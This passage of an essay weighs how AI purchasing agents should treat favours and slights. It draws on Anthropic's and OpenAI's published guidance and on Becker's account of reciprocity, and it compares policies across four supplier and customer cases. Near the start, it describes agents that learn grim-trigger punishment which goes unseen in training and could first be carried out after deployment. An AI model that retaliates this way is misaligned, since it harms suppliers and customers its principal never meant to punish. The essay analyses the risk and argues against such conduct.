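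Grim trigger is the most worrying example. If two agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a defection forever, neither defects during training. Neither ever carries out the punishment, so training can't correct its severity. The agents could first carry it out after deployment, in response to a single short box in a real warehouse.

A related risk is that training an agent to reciprocate in one setting changes how it behaves in others. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, warns that training in quite narrow behaviour often changes a model's broader understanding of what it is. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained to punish late suppliers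 might similarly conclude that it is the sort of agent that retaliates when wronged.

To make agents less spiteful, Macé and colleagues suggest scoring them on their own results instead of their rank, using fewer games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and filtering out human examples of pointless revenge. They warn that an agent seen as less spiteful may get worse offers, but they expect this effect to be small because others often can't tell how spiteful an agent is. They rate their proposals only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

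That reassurance is weaker for a commercial model, since any supplier can test it a hundred times and learn its habits. But a purchasing agent can fall back on contracts and other suppliers, and the powerful AI systems that most worry Macé and colleagues might not have those options. Their essay is theoretical. They also want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and say that there are not yet good tests for telling such punishment apart from spite.

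### Courtesy for everyone, trust according to the record

As a compromise, an agent could be polite and honest with everybody but trust people only as far as their record justifies. Politeness poses almost no risk to the principal, while misplaced trust can do serious harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier edition of the company's guidance on model behaviour, lists being misled by a third party as one way a model could come to pursue the wrong goal.

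Anthropic's guidance for Claude comes close to this compromise. Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of people it doesn't represent. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests". With other AI agents, however, Claude should be courteous "if they maintain basic courtesy also". It need not follow their instructions, and it can treat them with suspicion once they are clearly adversarial. This is a limited form of direct reciprocity. It is gentler than tit-for-tat because Claude responds to hostility with suspicion, which need not harm anyone.

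Making an agent's courtesy depend on the other agent's courtesy seems unnecessary. An agent that replies with a bare list of prices may have been built that way, and if two agents each wait for the other to be polite, both may stay curt. Askell and colleagues don't ask Claude to be rude to rude agents, so Claude could stay polite to them and still follow the guidance.

Withdrawing trust can also be a disguised punishment. An agent that still demands a deposit five years after one miscounted box is no longer acting on the evidence. One test is whether the agent would take the same precaution against an equal risk that was nobody's fault. If flooding on a road often delayed deliveries, the agent would order earlier and keep spare hinges in stock. It would have no reason to pay its invoices late, so doing that to a supplier who is often late would be retaliation.

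The drawback of this position is that supplier A might not help next time, after earning only a better forecast and a warm email.

### Returning good but not harm

In *Reciprocity* (1986), the philosopher Lawrence Becker argues that people have a moral obligation to make a fitting and proportionate return for the good they receive, which would support repaying supplier A. He rejects returning evil for evil. He argues that people should resist harm without doing harm in return, and should repair the harm they have done.

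A proportionate return is partly a matter of judgement. If A's help cost it £20 and saved the furniture maker £60, the return could match the cost, the saving or something in between. A payment of £50 falls within that range, and is more fitting than giving A the drawer-runner contract, which would come partly at supplier B's expense.

Becker was writing about people, so the obligation to A belongs to the owner, not the agent. But the agent can itself act on his point about repair. If it orders the same hinges twice by mistake and the supplier has already cut the metal, it should admit the error at once and ask the owner to cover the wasted work. Discussions of tit-for-tat mostly concern how to respond to other people's defections, but an agent that handles thousands of orders will sometimes defect too.

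An agent can return favours without returning harm if we measure both from the terms a newcomer would get. Better terms return a favour, and only worse terms count as returning harm. Someone might object that the two can't be separated, because supplier A will feel punished if it has enjoyed a 5 per cent preference for years and loses it after refusing to help. But losing the preference only puts A back where every other supplier starts.

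Suppliers will also try to win an agent's preference with small favours. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but favour rules where "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". An agent that decides case by case how much to return a favour creates such an incentive. By Anthropic's reasoning, a purchasing agent should therefore have a firm cap on what it may give in return.

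### Leaving it to the principal

An agent could also return favours and slights only when its principal tells it to. OpenAI's current guidance gives this approach some support. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) organises that guidance around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the work within the limits that OpenAI and the developers set.

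Care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms. A purchasing agent's decisions affect suppliers, and returning favours is a norm in many trades. The agent could therefore reasonably suggest returning a supplier's favour, but its owner would decide whether to do so.

A new part of the guidance covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. In the case of the March waiver, the record is useful as evidence of what the owner wants, which has little to do with debt. If she has thanked patient suppliers with small concessions before, that suggests she would want to do so again.

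It is unclear how far this guidance shapes behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The June discount is a difficult case, because the £300 belongs to an owner who has never said what she wants, and it is customary to give something back.

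Anthropic has been consulting law firms about the same difficulty, according to an October 2026 *Financial Times* report relayed by Colliander (2026) in *AI ska förhandla din lön*. The company asked how agents should represent people in tasks from haggling over goods to negotiating a salary. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, says the aim was to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. Under one proposal, the user would sign a document, much like a power of attorney, stating the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check back with its user, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The *Financial Times* report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

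Lawyers are a good model in several ways. A competent lawyer doesn't spend a client's money answering an insult from opposing counsel. Lawyers in the same town also face one another repeatedly, and a reputation for fair dealing helps all their clients. But a lawyer may not give up part of one client's claim to earn goodwill for the next. A developer whose model turns down bad offers for the sake of its other users faces the same conflict of interest, on a far larger scale.

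The little evidence available suggests that an agent can be considerate to the other side without doing much worse for its principal. Colliander reports that in *Project Swap*, agents told to be ruthless did only 0.02 better, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to see that everyone got a book they liked. Using Opus instead of Haiku made six times as much difference. Colliander also cites a study by Michelle Vaccaro of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. Both results count against the idea that a loyal agent has to be harsh, though neither concerns returned favours.

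Leaving everything to the owner has two weaknesses. First, most owners will give no instructions about favours, so the agent still needs a default. A signed mandate could help by having the owner state how much the agent may spend on returning favours and which broken promises she wants to hear about. Second, some owners will give vindictive instructions. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow a business's unexplained instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, and to give less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. By that standard, Claude should readily follow an instruction to "pay every invoice on the last day allowed" but not one to "cost this supplier as much as you can".

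### Four cases

The positions are easier to compare when they face the same events:

- **A generous supplier.** The hinge supplier, which waived a £200 fee in March, asks the agent not to claim the £300 discount for late delivery.
- **A rude customer.** A customer swears at the furniture maker's sales agent, then asks for a change of delivery date that other customers get free.
- **A broken promise.** A timber merchant's agent promised to hold a price of £900 until Friday, but charged £960 on Wednesday. It now offers to hold another price in return for a deposit.
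- **A price truce.** A rival cupboard maker's agent says that it stopped discounting a week ago, and asks the furniture maker's agent to do the same.

| The agent's policy | Generous supplier | Rude customer | Broken promise | Price truce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns both good and harm | Gives up £200 | Refuses or charges extra | Breaks a promise in return | Stops discounting as long as the rival does |
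| Ignores past treatment | Claims £300 | Agrees | Pays the deposit | Might accept for the profit |
| Courtesy for all, trust by record | Claims £300, but believes the new delivery date | Agrees politely | Asks what happened and pays only on delivery | Might accept if the rival is reliable |
| Returns good but not harm | Gives up £200 | Agrees | Asks for the £60 back and pays only on delivery | Might repay the rival's restraint |
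| Follows the principal's instructions | Asks the owner, or applies her rule | Agrees, unless she has a rule about abuse | Reports it and applies her rule | Does as she says |

With the generous supplier, the policies differ by £200, which may be worth spending if many more orders will follow. Asking the owner a one-line question would cost far less.

The rude customer is the easiest case, because charging him extra would lose goodwill and gain the furniture maker nothing. Only an agent that returns harm for harm would do so.

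Ignoring the broken promise is the worst policy, because it exposes the furniture maker to the same loss again. Breaking a promise in return is nearly as bad, and might punish the wrong party. The merchant's agent may have promised a price it had no authority to hold, or a manager may have overruled the agent. Asking what happened would reveal this, and the furniture maker could then get the next promise from someone who can keep it.

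None of the policies would reliably make the agent refuse the price truce. They base its treatment of the rival on the rival's conduct, and the rival has behaved well towards the furniture maker. But customers would bear the cost of the truce. The owner's consent wouldn't be enough, because the truce would be an unlawful agreement. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an employee who follows reasonable instructions but not an order to break the law. Whatever its policy on favours, the agent needs a separate rule against such deals. It should decline, keep a copy of the message and tell the owner.
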